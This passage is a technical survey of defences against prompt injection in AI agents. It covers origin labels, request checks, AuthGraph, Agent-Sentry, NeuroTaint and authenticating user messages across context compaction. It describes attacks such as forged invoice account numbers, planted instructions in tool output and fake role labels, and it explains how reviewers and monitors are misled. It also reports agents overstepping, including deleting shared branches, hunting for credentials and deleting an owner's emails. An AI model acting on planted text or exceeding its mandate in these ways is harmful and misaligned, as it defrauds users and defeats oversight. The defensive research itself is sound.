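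Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use. For each task, Chrome's design keeps one set of origins (roughly, websites) that the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. If the planner tries to visit a new site, a variant of the critic checks whether the site is relevant to the task. So if a malicious page hijacks an agent that is shopping for T-shirts, the agent should be unable to open the user's webmail. Because a web address can carry stolen data, ordinary code also limits the addresses the model generates to known, public ones. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act.

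These sets limit where data can go, but they don't record where each piece came from. A planted product review sits on the same site as the product, so the agent may be allowed to read it and act there. In such cases, Chrome relies on the critic, the user, and a detector that scans each page for planted instructions. The agent has to ask the user before it signs in with a saved password or opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. It is also meant to pause before a purchase, payment or message. The user would make the final decision on the Acme payment, but would still have to notice that the account number was wrong.

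Google runs automated attacks against the agent and pays outsiders up to $20,000 for breaking through its security boundaries. Parker says Google uses the attack success rate to judge changes to the system, but doesn't give the rate. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same protections and says the critic vetoes a hijacked agent's action "instantly", but doesn't give an attack success rate or a false alarm rate.

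### The reviewer in Codex

OpenAI made a different choice about what the checker reads. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the action awaiting approval, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up, though it rarely does.

This reviewer can see the Acme invoice, so it could check that the account number in the payment matched the one on the invoice. That would catch a number the agent had invented, but not one the attacker had put on the invoice. If the conversation also contained an older invoice with a different number, the reviewer might notice the change, which Claude Code's classifier couldn't do. But because the reviewer reads these documents, an attacker can plant instructions addressed to it. Trębacz and colleagues say that they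 found ways to mislead it into approving commands in their own attack tests, and that it doesn't guarantee security.

The reviewer runs only when the agent asks to leave its sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network. In an illustration based on use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of every 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews.

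The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. Since users approve almost everything, some of its refusals may have been right. The dangerous actions it was tested on were all synthetic. It caught 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of planted-instruction attacks that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included deletions and tampering, it caught 90.2% of the attacks. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional attacks it missed weren't serious enough to block.

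Anthropic paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex reviewer. But only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded with permission checks off, about two in 2,160, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

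Without restrictions, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. The sandbox and the reviewer together therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked, but the test doesn't separate their effects. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. Comparing the two products doesn't show whether a checker works better with or without tool results, because they also use different models.

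### Overeager agents and hijacked ones

Anthropic's engineers tuned their classifier mainly on overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because they had real examples of both. In two of these examples, the agent overstepped although nobody had planted anything to mislead it. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. In the other, the agent hit a login error and started searching for other credentials.

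A request check can catch a hijacked agent the same way it catches an overeager one, since it judges the action and not its cause. Overeager actions are harder to judge, though, because they are usually close to what the user asked for, and the checker has to decide how far the user's consent extends. Sending secret keys to a stranger has nothing to do with most requests. This probably explains why auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions but 5.7% of data leaks, and why the Codex reviewer also did best on blatant attacks.

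An attacker can exploit this by choosing an action close to the request, as in the Acme payment. A check that does well on stolen keys may therefore still miss false invoices. Results on overeager agents also don't predict how well a check will stop attackers, because an overeager agent isn't choosing its words to get past the check.

### Products that use origin labels

Microsoft has started adding FIDES to products experimentally. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it in May as an optional part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. FIDES still treats the output of any tool the developer forgets to label as trusted, and one untrusted item still taints the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly removes it. Microsoft is considering relaxing labels after compaction, which would reduce label explosion but could also let laundered text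 through.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an experimental setting that keeps one label for the agent's whole context. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the attack this setting is meant to stop: a stranger posts a public bug report that asks for information from a private repository. Once the agent has read both the report and the repository, its context is labeled untrusted and private, so the software won't let it post the answer publicly. The setting covers only some of GitHub's own tools.

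GitHub's tool server can supply the labels, but they are crude. It marks content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. If an employee saved Acme's invoice to a private repository, the false account number would be labeled trusted.

The clearest example of origin labels in general use is GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents on routine jobs such as sorting bug reports. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) dates its full release to 28 October. According to GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, the software ranks content by who wrote it and whether a maintainer (someone who helps run the project) has accepted it. It removes anything below a chosen level before the agent sees it.

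In public repositories, GitHub by default lets the agent see only content that comes from project members and other trusted accounts or that a maintainer has endorsed. A maintainer can endorse a stranger's bug report by adding a tag or, if the project allows it, a thumbs-up. The agent therefore never reads untrusted text. But an agent that sorts bug reports from the public would see few of them, so GitHub suggests a lower filtering level for that work. Private repositories have no automatic filter.

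The filter's built-in list of trusted accounts includes Copilot, so if Copilot repeated a stranger's planted instruction in a comment, the filter would treat the comment as approved. The software tracks which data is private but doesn't yet stop the agent from leaking it. Workflows give the agent read-only access by default and leave changes to separate jobs with limited permissions. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections don't cover custom jobs, or workflows whose owners give the agent direct permission to write.

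## The case for combining origin and request

A request check would let the agent pay the false Acme invoice, because the user asked for a payment. A rule based only on origin would stop that payment, but would also block Acme's genuine invoices and many other legitimate uses of outside data.

Some researchers therefore combine the two approaches. They trace each argument of a tool call to its source, then check whether the user's request allows that source to supply it. MemLineage's operators can already set such rules for particular fields, but a combined check derives them from each request.

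Suppose the user says, "Pay yesterday's Acme invoice to the account in our supplier register." The amount can come from the invoice, but the account number must come from the register. A combined check would accept the amount, even though a stranger could have written it, and would block an account number supplied by an attacker. A strict origin rule would block the payment because the amount came from the invoice. A check that tested only whether the plan included a payment would allow the attacker's account number as well as the register's.

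If the user says only "Pay yesterday's Acme invoice," the natural reading is that the invoice may supply both details, so the false account number passes the check. The check would still block a number from anywhere else, such as a stranger's email claiming that Acme has changed banks. A stricter reading that never lets an invoice supply an account number would stop the attack, but it would also block the first payment to every new supplier.

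### AuthGraph

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AuthGraph, a system that applies this idea to every important argument. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to a calendar. An attacker has altered a hotel listing so that it recommends a false flight code and sends the agent to a web page to verify it. Because the user did ask for a flight, a check on the tool's name would allow the booking, even though the code came from the hotel listing when it should have come from the flight search.

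Before the run, a planner model writes an authorisation graph. Like PlanGuard's planner, it sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, so planted text can't influence the graph. The graph lists the expected tool calls in order and gives each security-critical argument one of four permitted origins:

- the user's own words
- an exact value, such as an ID, from the output of named tools
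- something the agent worked out from the output of named tools, such as a summary
- any source

The software skips any argument that has no rule, so a planner that forgets one leaves a gap.

A second model builds a graph of the actual run. It reads everything the agent read, including planted text, and records which inputs seem to have led to which decisions. Planted text could mislead this model, so the comparison uses only the graph's list of tool calls and ignores the model's account of where values came from. The software searches the tools' original output for the values instead. A plain log of the calls could probably supply the same list.

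AuthGraph then applies three checks:

1. If the agent has finished the planned steps and calls a tool that the plan doesn't permit, the software blocks the call.
2. If the agent calls an unexpected tool before then, a model decides whether it is a harmless extra step. The model leans towards allowing tools that only read.
3. If the tool is permitted, the software looks for each argument in the sources that may supply it. If it can't find an exact match, a model decides.

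In the example, the visit to the web page fails the second check. The flight code fails the third, because it appears in the hotel listing but not in the flight search results.

However, the published instructions for the model in the third check seem to undermine this result. The model receives only the output of the approved tools, and it may reject a value only if it can quote a planted instruction from that output demanding the value. The flight search results contain no such instruction, so a model that followed its instructions literally would allow the false code.

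Some requests, such as "reply to urgent emails," leave later steps open. The planner can mark a step for replanning and list the tools that the new steps may use. It then reads the emails to write the rest of the plan, so text planted in an email can influence the new steps, but those steps can use only the listed tools.

Wang and colleagues tested AuthGraph with GPT-4o, an old model. Utility here is without an attack:

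| Defence | Attack success, AgentDojo | Utility, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDyn | Utility, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 2% | 76% | 2% | 7% |
| DRIFT | 2% | 70% | 1% | 30% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |

AuthGraph's advantage is largest on AgentDyn, where the agent has to change its plan as it works. It did less well there with GPT-4o-mini, whose utility fell from 50% to 37%. On AgentDojo, tasks took 1.9 times as long and used 4.2 times as many tokens as with no defence.

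Removing the check on argument sources raised attack success on AgentDojo from 1% to 18%. This is direct evidence for the combined approach, because those attacks had passed the checks on which tools the agent used.

### When the permitted source is poisoned

AuthGraph would not stop the Acme attack if the request let the invoice supply the account number. The software would find the false number in the invoice, which is where it expected to find it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain it formally. Let π(t) be what AuthGraph can observe about a run t, namely the order of the tools and the kind of source behind each argument. If an attacker changes only a value inside a permitted source, a legitimate run t₁ and an attacked run t₂ look the same:

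π(t₁) = π(t₂)

Any check that uses only π must then give both runs the same verdict. To tell Acme's real account number from the false one, the software would need other data to compare the number with, such as a supplier register or an earlier payment.

In about 40% of AgentDyn's tasks, the user explicitly tells the agent to rely on outside content in this way. Among 60 samples, Wang and colleagues found two attacks that succeeded for this reason, and they left both out of their scores. They argue that the harm follows from the user's choice to trust the source, not from a failure of the defence.

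That argument overstates what the user agreed to. In one example, the user asks the agent to invite Alice to a code repository and says her details are in a file. An attacker has added a line to the file telling the agent to invite someone else. The user trusted the file for Alice's address, not for instructions on whom to invite.

### Agent-Sentry

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, use an agent's past behaviour as well as the current request. They reason that most agents serve a narrow purpose, so legitimate runs tend to resemble one another. Whenever their agent calls a tool, it also reports where each argument came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Up to three layers then check any call that changes something:

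1. A classifier compares the order of the calls and the sources of their arguments with patterns from earlier runs. It allows the call, blocks it or passes it on.
2. Software looks up sensitive values, such as account numbers, in a list taken from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the call if the values are known and come from trusted sources.
3. A model judge compares any remaining call with the user's request. It also reads short excerpts from the untrusted text that supplied the arguments.

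The first layer has two versions. One is a machine-learning classifier that uses 17 features of the run. The other combines 11 hand-written tests into rules by searching for combinations that appear only in legitimate calls or only in malicious ones.

Together, the layers can distinguish two uses of the same value. In one benchmark, some users ask the agent to email a contact called Lily, while in other tasks an attacker tries to get the agent to email her. A list of permitted addresses would either allow both emails or block both. Agent-Sentry passes the email the attacker wants sent to the judge because the address came from untrusted text, and the judge blocks it because the user never asked for an email.

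Sequeira and colleagues also discuss a request to pay the bill in a file called bills.txt, which is similar to the Acme case. The account number is new and comes from untrusted text, so the call goes to the judge. The judge accepts values that appear as ordinary information and rejects those that come with a command, such as "use this account instead." Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks just like a real one.

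If the company had paid Acme before, the list of known values could include the genuine number but would not include the false one. That might have helped, but the second layer passes on even a known value if it came from an untrusted source, and the judge doesn't receive the list.

The headline result is that Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful attacks and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. For that test, however, the researchers built the rules and the list of known values from the same runs they used to evaluate them. They say this matches what Progent and CaMeL learn about the benchmarks through their policies. On new runs, Agent-Sentry blocked about as many attacks but interrupted more legitimate work:

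| Source of the patterns | Rules: legitimate runs allowed | Rules: attacks blocked | Classifier: legitimate runs allowed | Classifier: attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test runs themselves | 95.1% | 94.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Mainly other runs from the same benchmarks | 87.1% | 93.2% | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| A separate benchmark only | 79.1% | 95.0% | 64.4% | 90.9% |

The classifier did worse partly because AgentDojo and AgentDyn supplied only 126 legitimate runs across seven agents. All the tests replayed recorded runs, so they show which runs the checks would have interrupted, but not whether the agent could have recovered.

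The researchers built the separate benchmark themselves, with 5,380 runs. When they trained and tested the classifier version on different parts of it, the system allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. Most of the benchmark's requests give at least one sensitive detail, such as the account number, which makes an attacker's value easier to detect. Sequeira and colleagues consider such requests more realistic, but people who ask an agent to pay an invoice often want it to find the account number.

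On the same benchmark, the judge alone allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, almost matching the full system. With a less carefully tuned prompt, those figures fell to 82.0% and 75.5%. The researchers therefore use the judge as little as possible, and the classifier version sends it only 3.1% of decisions.

Reports of where values came from are another weak point, because the model that writes them may already be following planted text. Agent-Sentry checks whether the claimed source contains the value and searches earlier untrusted text for it. These checks catch an agent that claims to have copied an attacker's address from the user's request. They are less useful when the agent has reworded or calculated the value.

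### NeuroTaint's audit after the run

NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, reconstructs the path from source to sink after the agent has finished. It can show an investigator which document influenced a payment, but it can't stop the payment. Its provenance graph has a node for each tool call and taint labels on the edges. NeuroTaint saves the whole graph between sessions, so the labels return when the agent retrieves stored text.

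Retrieving tainted text doesn't raise an alarm by itself. NeuroTaint waits until the agent calls a sink, such as the payment tool, and then applies up to four tests for copied or paraphrased content:

1. It looks for an exact copy of a random marker that it added to the source text when the agent first read it.
2. It finds the longest sequence that appears in the same order in the source and the sink's arguments, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of at least 0.15 normally counts as a match.
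3. It converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar they are. The usual threshold is 0.60, rising to 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
4. It splits a long source into short passages and compares each with the sink, in case one planted sentence is hidden in a long page.

The first test requires software to add the marker during the run, so not everything happens afterwards.

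A source can also influence an action without any of its text appearing in the arguments. For example, an attacker might plant a policy that requires the agent to forward customer emails to a new address. If the four tests find nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the suspect source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found," and prompts a model to predict whether the agent would still have made the call. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the action.

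This is a prediction, because NeuroTaint doesn't run the agent again. It also replaces only one source at a time. An attacker who planted the same instruction in two places might escape detection, because replacing either copy would leave the other.

The researchers tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they built with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content is meant to influence a sink. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, while FIDES scored 0.522. Of the 30 scenarios that cross sessions or agents, NeuroTaint detected 28 and FIDES detected five.

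The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage. FIDES is designed to block actions that break a policy, but TaintBench scores it on whether it detects that particular content reached a sink. The FIDES baseline also raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which suggests a problem with the set-up. On two established benchmarks of unsafe behaviour, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, the two systems scored almost the same.

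The TaintBench labels reflect what the researchers designed each scenario to do, so a scenario counted as one that a detector should find even in runs where the agent ignored the planted text. This is a bigger problem with agents that resist attacks. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the share of labelled cases that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%, probably in part because the agent had refused to act.

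NeuroTaint also raised false alarms in all 14 scenarios where the agent's output covered the same topic as an untrusted source but didn't come from it. Similar meaning is therefore weak evidence of origin. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed everything NeuroTaint flagged, it removed all 16 false alarms but also dismissed eight real cases.

In the Acme case, NeuroTaint would probably trace the account number to the invoice, because the agent has to copy it exactly. It would do the same for a genuine invoice, so someone would still have to decide whether the payment was wrong.

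### Causal tests during a run

AgentSentry (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a different system from Agent-Sentry, tests the influence of untrusted text before the agent acts. Each time a tool returns data, it replays the agent's next decision without carrying out any action the agent proposes in the replay.

The software runs up to four replays. The first uses the real request and the original tool output. The second replaces the request with a fixed question that asks the model whether the output contains text meant to control the agent, and to quote any it finds. The software then removes the quoted passages and repeats both replays with the cleaned output.

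The most important comparison keeps the user's request the same and changes only the tool output:

D = p(a | request, original output) − p(a | request, cleaned output)

Here a is the action the agent is about to take, and p is the share of replays in which it proposes exactly that action. The tests used one replay of each kind, so D was 1 if the action disappeared after cleaning and 0 if it remained. AgentSentry raises an alarm if D is positive and cleaning also removes the action that the planted text produced in the other pair of replays. It can also raise one if influence builds up over several steps, or if the agent later proposes an action that an earlier replay revealed.

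In one test of AgentSentry, a user asked an agent to schedule a lunch, but a note planted in a calendar entry told the agent to forward the user's unread emails to an attacker. When AgentSentry removed the note, the agent's first two actions, looking up a contact and creating the event, stayed the same. The agent no longer took the third action, reading the unread emails, so AgentSentry blocked it.

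After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned output. In a test on office tasks under attack, the agent completed 92.3% of the users' tasks when it continued this way, compared with 55.4% when AgentSentry stopped the run at each alarm.

Zhang and colleagues compared AgentSentry with two other defences that test influence. CausalArmor removes pieces of untrusted text to measure how strongly each one affects the agent, then cleans those with too much influence. AttriGuard reruns the agent for each proposed tool call, with a version of the outside data that has less power to direct it. The ranges below cover three models on AgentDojo:

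| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Legitimate tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | 12.0–13.0% | 48.1–55.9% | 45.4–66.0% |
| AttriGuard | 1.5–7.3% | 67.7–74.9% | 20.6–25.8% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 71.7–82.5% | 2.1–5.2% |

AgentSentry's developers ran all of these tests themselves, and two of the three models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, are old. No attack succeeded in 949 cases per model, but the true success rate of similar attacks could still be as high as 0.39%.

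AgentSentry did less well when attacks developed over a longer period. Eleven attacks succeeded in 96 workflows with delayed instructions, poisoned memories or instructions split across several documents. AgentSentry also interrupted nine of 96 matching harmless workflows. Its replays slowed legitimate AgentDojo tasks, which took 38 seconds on average, compared with 17 without the defence.

False values remain a problem. In a separate test with attacks designed around AgentSentry's methods, the only two that succeeded presented a false recipient as ordinary information. AgentSentry removes instructions and keeps facts, so Acme's false account number would probably stay in the cleaned invoice and the payment would look unchanged. Removing the whole invoice would change the payment, but so would removing a genuine one, because the user asked the agent to rely on the invoice. A causal test can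 show that a document determined an argument, but not whether its contents are true.

### A detector whose author withdrew it

Some detectors rely only on a log of which tools the agent called and in what order. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studies whether such a log is enough to detect attacks through memory. The answer depends first on whether the log records memory reads.

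In some agents, the model has to call a tool to read its memory. If the attacker's address is available only through that tool, the agent has to read memory before it can send anything to the attacker. Leong found this pattern in all 289 successful attacks of this kind.

In other agents, as in Hermes, software adds memories to the prompt automatically, so the log of the agent's tool calls doesn't show that a memory was the source of an attack. In all 141 successful attacks in one such test, the agent acted without first reading the planted text through a tool. Operators can fix this by having the software log each memory it adds.

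Even with a complete log, the pattern is a poor sign of an attack. An agent that looks up a project deadline and emails it to a colleague also reads memory before sending. Leong's detector flagged every harmless session with this pattern. Across 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, it raised false alarms in 24.7% of those where reading memory was optional and 57.6% of those where it was required.

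At these rates, false alarms would greatly outnumber correct ones. If 100 of 10,000 sessions were attacks, the detector would catch about 98 of them but also flag at least 2,400 harmless sessions, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct.

An earlier version of the paper recommended using the detector as a first filter, followed by a check on the email's recipient. Leong withdrew that advice after testing the recipient check on 129 legitimate emails to people outside the organisation. The recipient check alone flagged all 129, and the two checks together still flagged 58. The detector showed that the agent had read its memory, but not whether the recipient's address came from there or whether the user had asked for the email.

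## Does a record of who said what survive summarising?

Origin labels and request checks both depend on knowing which words came from the user. Compaction can erase that information, because a model rewrites the user's messages, the documents the agent read and the agent's own remarks into a single summary.

Summarising can do harm even without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. In February 2026 the agent lost that instruction during compaction and deleted over 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

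The software usually keeps the full conversation on disk, but the model stops reading it. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates that using Claude Fable 5 to produce a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore don't summarise the stored history afresh for every request. They carry the summary forward and later summarise it again along with whatever has happened since. The model has to choose what to keep before the user's next request arrives, so automatic compaction in Claude Code keeps what it "guesses is important", according to Anthropic's documentation.

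### Where the summary goes

In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied how compaction affects a request check. Most of their tests used Progent, in which a model they call the policy generator writes the rules. This model takes the latest message marked as the user's to be the request.

In the main example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. The agent looks up the transactions, and one of them contains a planted instruction to pay an attacker. The agent tries to make the payment, but Progent blocks it because a question about spending doesn't call for a transfer. At this point the prompt still holds the question under the user's role and the transaction under a tool's role.

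The conversation then nears the context limit and the software compacts it. The summary covers the question and the transactions, and lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. The software puts the summary into the prompt as a message from the user. When the user asks the agent to continue, the policy generator treats the summary as part of the request and writes a rule that allows one transfer, to the attacker's account. Progent enforces this rule correctly, and the payment goes through.

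Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, and the summary took the place of the user's request in all of them. Codex compacted so often because they set a low token limit. The code of eight other agents and toolkits, including Gemini CLI and OpenHands, inserts the summary in the same way. Codex did all its compaction locally in these tests, so the study didn't cover compaction on OpenAI's servers, which OpenAI's *Compaction* describes.

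To isolate the effect of where the summary was placed, the researchers changed only what the policy generator read as the user's request. When it read the summary as the request, the new policy allowed something extra in 21 of 30 runs and named the attacker's account in 16. When the same summaries were supplied as tool results, the policy didn't change in any of 28 runs. Restating the user's own request widened the policy in five of 30 runs but never added the attacker's account.

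The wording of the summary also affected the policy. When a summary kept the attacker's account without any warning, the policy included the account in 349 of 536 cases. When the summary used a word such as "suspicious" or "untrusted", it did so in only 7 of 230. Leaving the account out of the summary kept it out of the policy, but some policies then put no limit on the recipient, and 78 of 410 banking policies of this kind would still have let the agent pay the attacker.

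### When the user has already given the account

GPT-4o mini, an old model, wrote most of those summaries. Newer models are much better at spotting planted instructions. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address, but they rarely flagged false data.

Fei and colleagues tested this with a case in which the user gives the agent their landlord's correct account number and asks what a notice from the landlord says. An attacker has altered the notice to include a different account number, but has added no instruction. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

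The two newer models wrote 320 summaries of such conversations, using the compaction prompts from Claude Code and Codex. They flagged the false number in only about 9% of them. The table shows how often the resulting policy would have let the agent pay the attacker:

| What the policy generator read | GPT-4o as generator | GPT-5.5 as generator |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | 290 of 320 (91%) | 189 of 320 (59%) |
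| The user's own messages | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The summaries recorded the notice's account next to the one the user had given, and the generators often allowed payment to the notice's account. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-4o on the same summaries but still failed more than half the time. When GPT-5.5 read the user's own messages, it always allowed payment to the account the user had given.

A wrong policy doesn't always lead to a wrong payment. With GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, the attacker received the money in 33 of 80 runs under policies made from the summary.

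Neither Claude Code nor Codex uses Progent, so these rates measure what would happen if someone built a request check on their summaries. In a small test with live Claude Code sessions, the summaries listed the false number as the rent account given in the notice, without a warning. The policies Progent made from these summaries allowed the redirected payment in four of five sessions.

### Why the first policy isn't enough

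Progent normally makes its policy once, from the first request of the session. Neither a later summary nor the user's later requests can change it. For example, a policy written for a question about March spending won't let the agent pay the rent when the user later asks it to. In sessions with two tasks and no attack, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions (12%) with the original policy and in 41 of 60 (68%) with a new policy for each request. Fei and colleagues therefore used a new policy for each request, which also allows the summary to influence the policy.

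The policy generator needs everything the user has said, including messages from before the compaction. The latest message, "Pay this month's rent", contains no account number, and policies made from it alone didn't restrict the recipient in any session of the rent test.

Progent can pick up a false account from a document even before any compaction. In 8 of 80 rent sessions, it added a payment to the attacker's account when it updated its rules from tool results.

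### What text alone can show

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any system that reads only text, with nothing outside the text to show who wrote which part. A summariser followed by a policy generator is such a system. Suppose the text includes a record, such as a landlord's notice, that contains an account number. The record may be genuine or forged. Let p_L be the chance that the system allows payment to that account when a legitimate source wrote the record, and p_A the chance when an attacker did. Then

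p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A) = ½ Σₜ |P_L(t) − P_A(t)|

P_L(t) is the probability that the system reads text t when the record is genuine, and P_A(t) is the probability that it reads t when the record is forged. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no text in common.

For example, suppose that 90% of genuine notices and 70% of forged ones include a reference number, and that they don't differ in any other way. The distance is

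½ (|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2

A system that accepts only notices with a reference number would accept 90% of the genuine ones and 70% of the forged ones. No looser or stricter rule can widen this gap of 20 percentage points. If the attacker adds reference numbers to 90% of the forgeries, every system will accept forged notices as often as genuine ones.

This is because the system's chance of accepting a text depends only on the text, not on who wrote it. Its overall acceptance rates for genuine and forged records can therefore differ only if some texts are more common in one group than in the other. The difference in rates is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of texts.

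This helps explain why models flag planted instructions but miss false account numbers. A planted command stands out because landlords' notices don't normally contain commands addressed to an AI agent. But they often contain account numbers, and a false one looks like a real one. A better summariser or prompt could bring a system closer to the limit but not past it.

Despite this limit, a system can still prefer the account number the user gave, as long as it has a record of which number that was. Before compaction, the role tags provide that record. In the rent test, policies made from the user's own messages avoided the attacker's account because they didn't take the notice into account, so they would also have blocked the new number if the landlord really had changed banks.

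### Authenticating the user's messages

The remedy that Fei and colleagues propose is to give the agent and the policy generator different things to read. The agent still gets the summary. The generator gets only the user's messages, word for word, through what the researchers call a witnessed-request gate:

1. When a message arrives from the user, the software numbers it and attaches a tag computed with a secret key. Nobody without the key can make a valid tag for a different message.
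2. At compaction, a trusted program copies every tagged message unchanged and computes another tag for the complete list, in order. A model may summarise everything else.
3. Before the policy generator runs, the gate checks all the tags and confirms that the messages are numbered 1 to m, where m is the number tagged so far in the session. It then passes only those messages to the generator.

If any check fails, the agent gets a policy that allows no tool calls. An attacker can therefore stop the agent from working but can't add to its permissions through the summary.

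The tags on single messages stop an attacker from inserting a forged one, and the check on order stops them from replaying an old request. The count stops them from dropping the user's last message, which might have been a cancellation.

The researchers also prove that a policy made this way is very unlikely to name an attacker's account by accident. The probability is at most ℓ² × 2^(−h), where ℓ is the length of the policy in characters and h is how hard the account number is to guess, measured in bits. For a random 18-digit number, h is about 60, so the chance that a 2,000-character policy contains it is at most about four in a trillion. A policy can still allow the payment without naming the account if the user's request leaves the recipient open.

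They tested the gate by replaying 40 AgentDojo runs that contained planted instructions, with GPT-4o mini as the agent:

| Source of the policy | What the agent read | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
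| Gate | User's messages, no summary | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, no compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

Zero successes in 40 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. The simpler fix of moving the summary out of the user's place also did almost as well as the gate in these tests. A stronger argument for the gate is its use for requests like the one to pay the rent, where the latest message lacks a detail that the user gave earlier.

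In those rent sessions, the agent tried 34 times to pay the attacker while the gate was in use, and the gate's policy blocked every attempt.

The agent completed the most tasks after compaction when it read no summary. AgentDojo tasks are short, so it could probably look things up again. In an hours-long coding session, an agent with only the user's messages would lose much more of its work.

Fei and colleagues also tried eight ways of tampering with the stored messages, including forging, replaying and reordering them. In all 608 trials, the gate passed on either the user's exact words or nothing. A simpler filter, which keeps user messages and drops anything marked as a summary, gave the generator the same text as the gate when everything stayed inside one program, but it accepted replayed messages when they passed through a file the agent could write to. If the software keeps the user's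 messages somewhere the agent can't write, the secret keys are unnecessary.

The checks take less than half a millisecond per request, but nobody has yet built the gate into a product. The list of messages also grows throughout a session, so in a very long session it might not fit in the generator's context window.

### Values the user leaves to a document

The gate shows what the user wrote, but the user may not have supplied the important detail. If the user writes only "Pay yesterday's Acme invoice", the tagged messages are identical whether the invoice is genuine or forged. Fei and colleagues prove that their limit still applies here. Unless something authenticates the invoice's source, such as a signature from a tool the company trusts, a check cannot refuse forged invoices more often than genuine ones that look the same.

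A policy made only from the user's messages also can't include an account that appears only in the invoice, so it has to block the payment or leave the recipient unrestricted. The researchers saw both outcomes when the user asked the agent to do what the landlord's notice requested. With GPT-4o as the generator, none of 80 policies made from the user's messages allowed payment to the attacker's account, while with GPT-5.5, eight did. Policies made from the summary allowed it in over 95% of cases with either generator.

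Text that the user pastes into a message also gets a valid tag, so the "Summarize with AI" prompts that Microsoft found would pass through the gate.

### Typed and flattened roles

A month earlier, *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) had located the fault in an earlier step, when the software prepares the conversation for the summariser. Agents store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a field for its role. Some pass this list to the summariser unchanged, but others flatten it into a single text and mark each speaker with an ordinary written label. If a document contains text that looks like one of these labels, the summariser can't distinguish the document's content from the user's words.

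Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in conversations from nine coding agents and ran each agent's own compaction prompt on three frontier models. Another model judged whether the summary presented the approval as the user's own instruction:

| How the summariser receives roles | Agents | Approval attributed to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened into text | pi, opencode, Aider | 100% |
| Flattened into text | OpenHands | 93% |
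| Flattened into text | Cline | 87% |
| Kept as typed fields | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0% |

Each agent had 15 runs, so the true rate for any one of the typed agents could be as high as about 20%, but the split is still very clear. When Dabirsiaghi planted the same words in pi without the imitation label, in a separate set of runs, the rate fell from 87% to 6%, which suggests that the label caused most of the effect.

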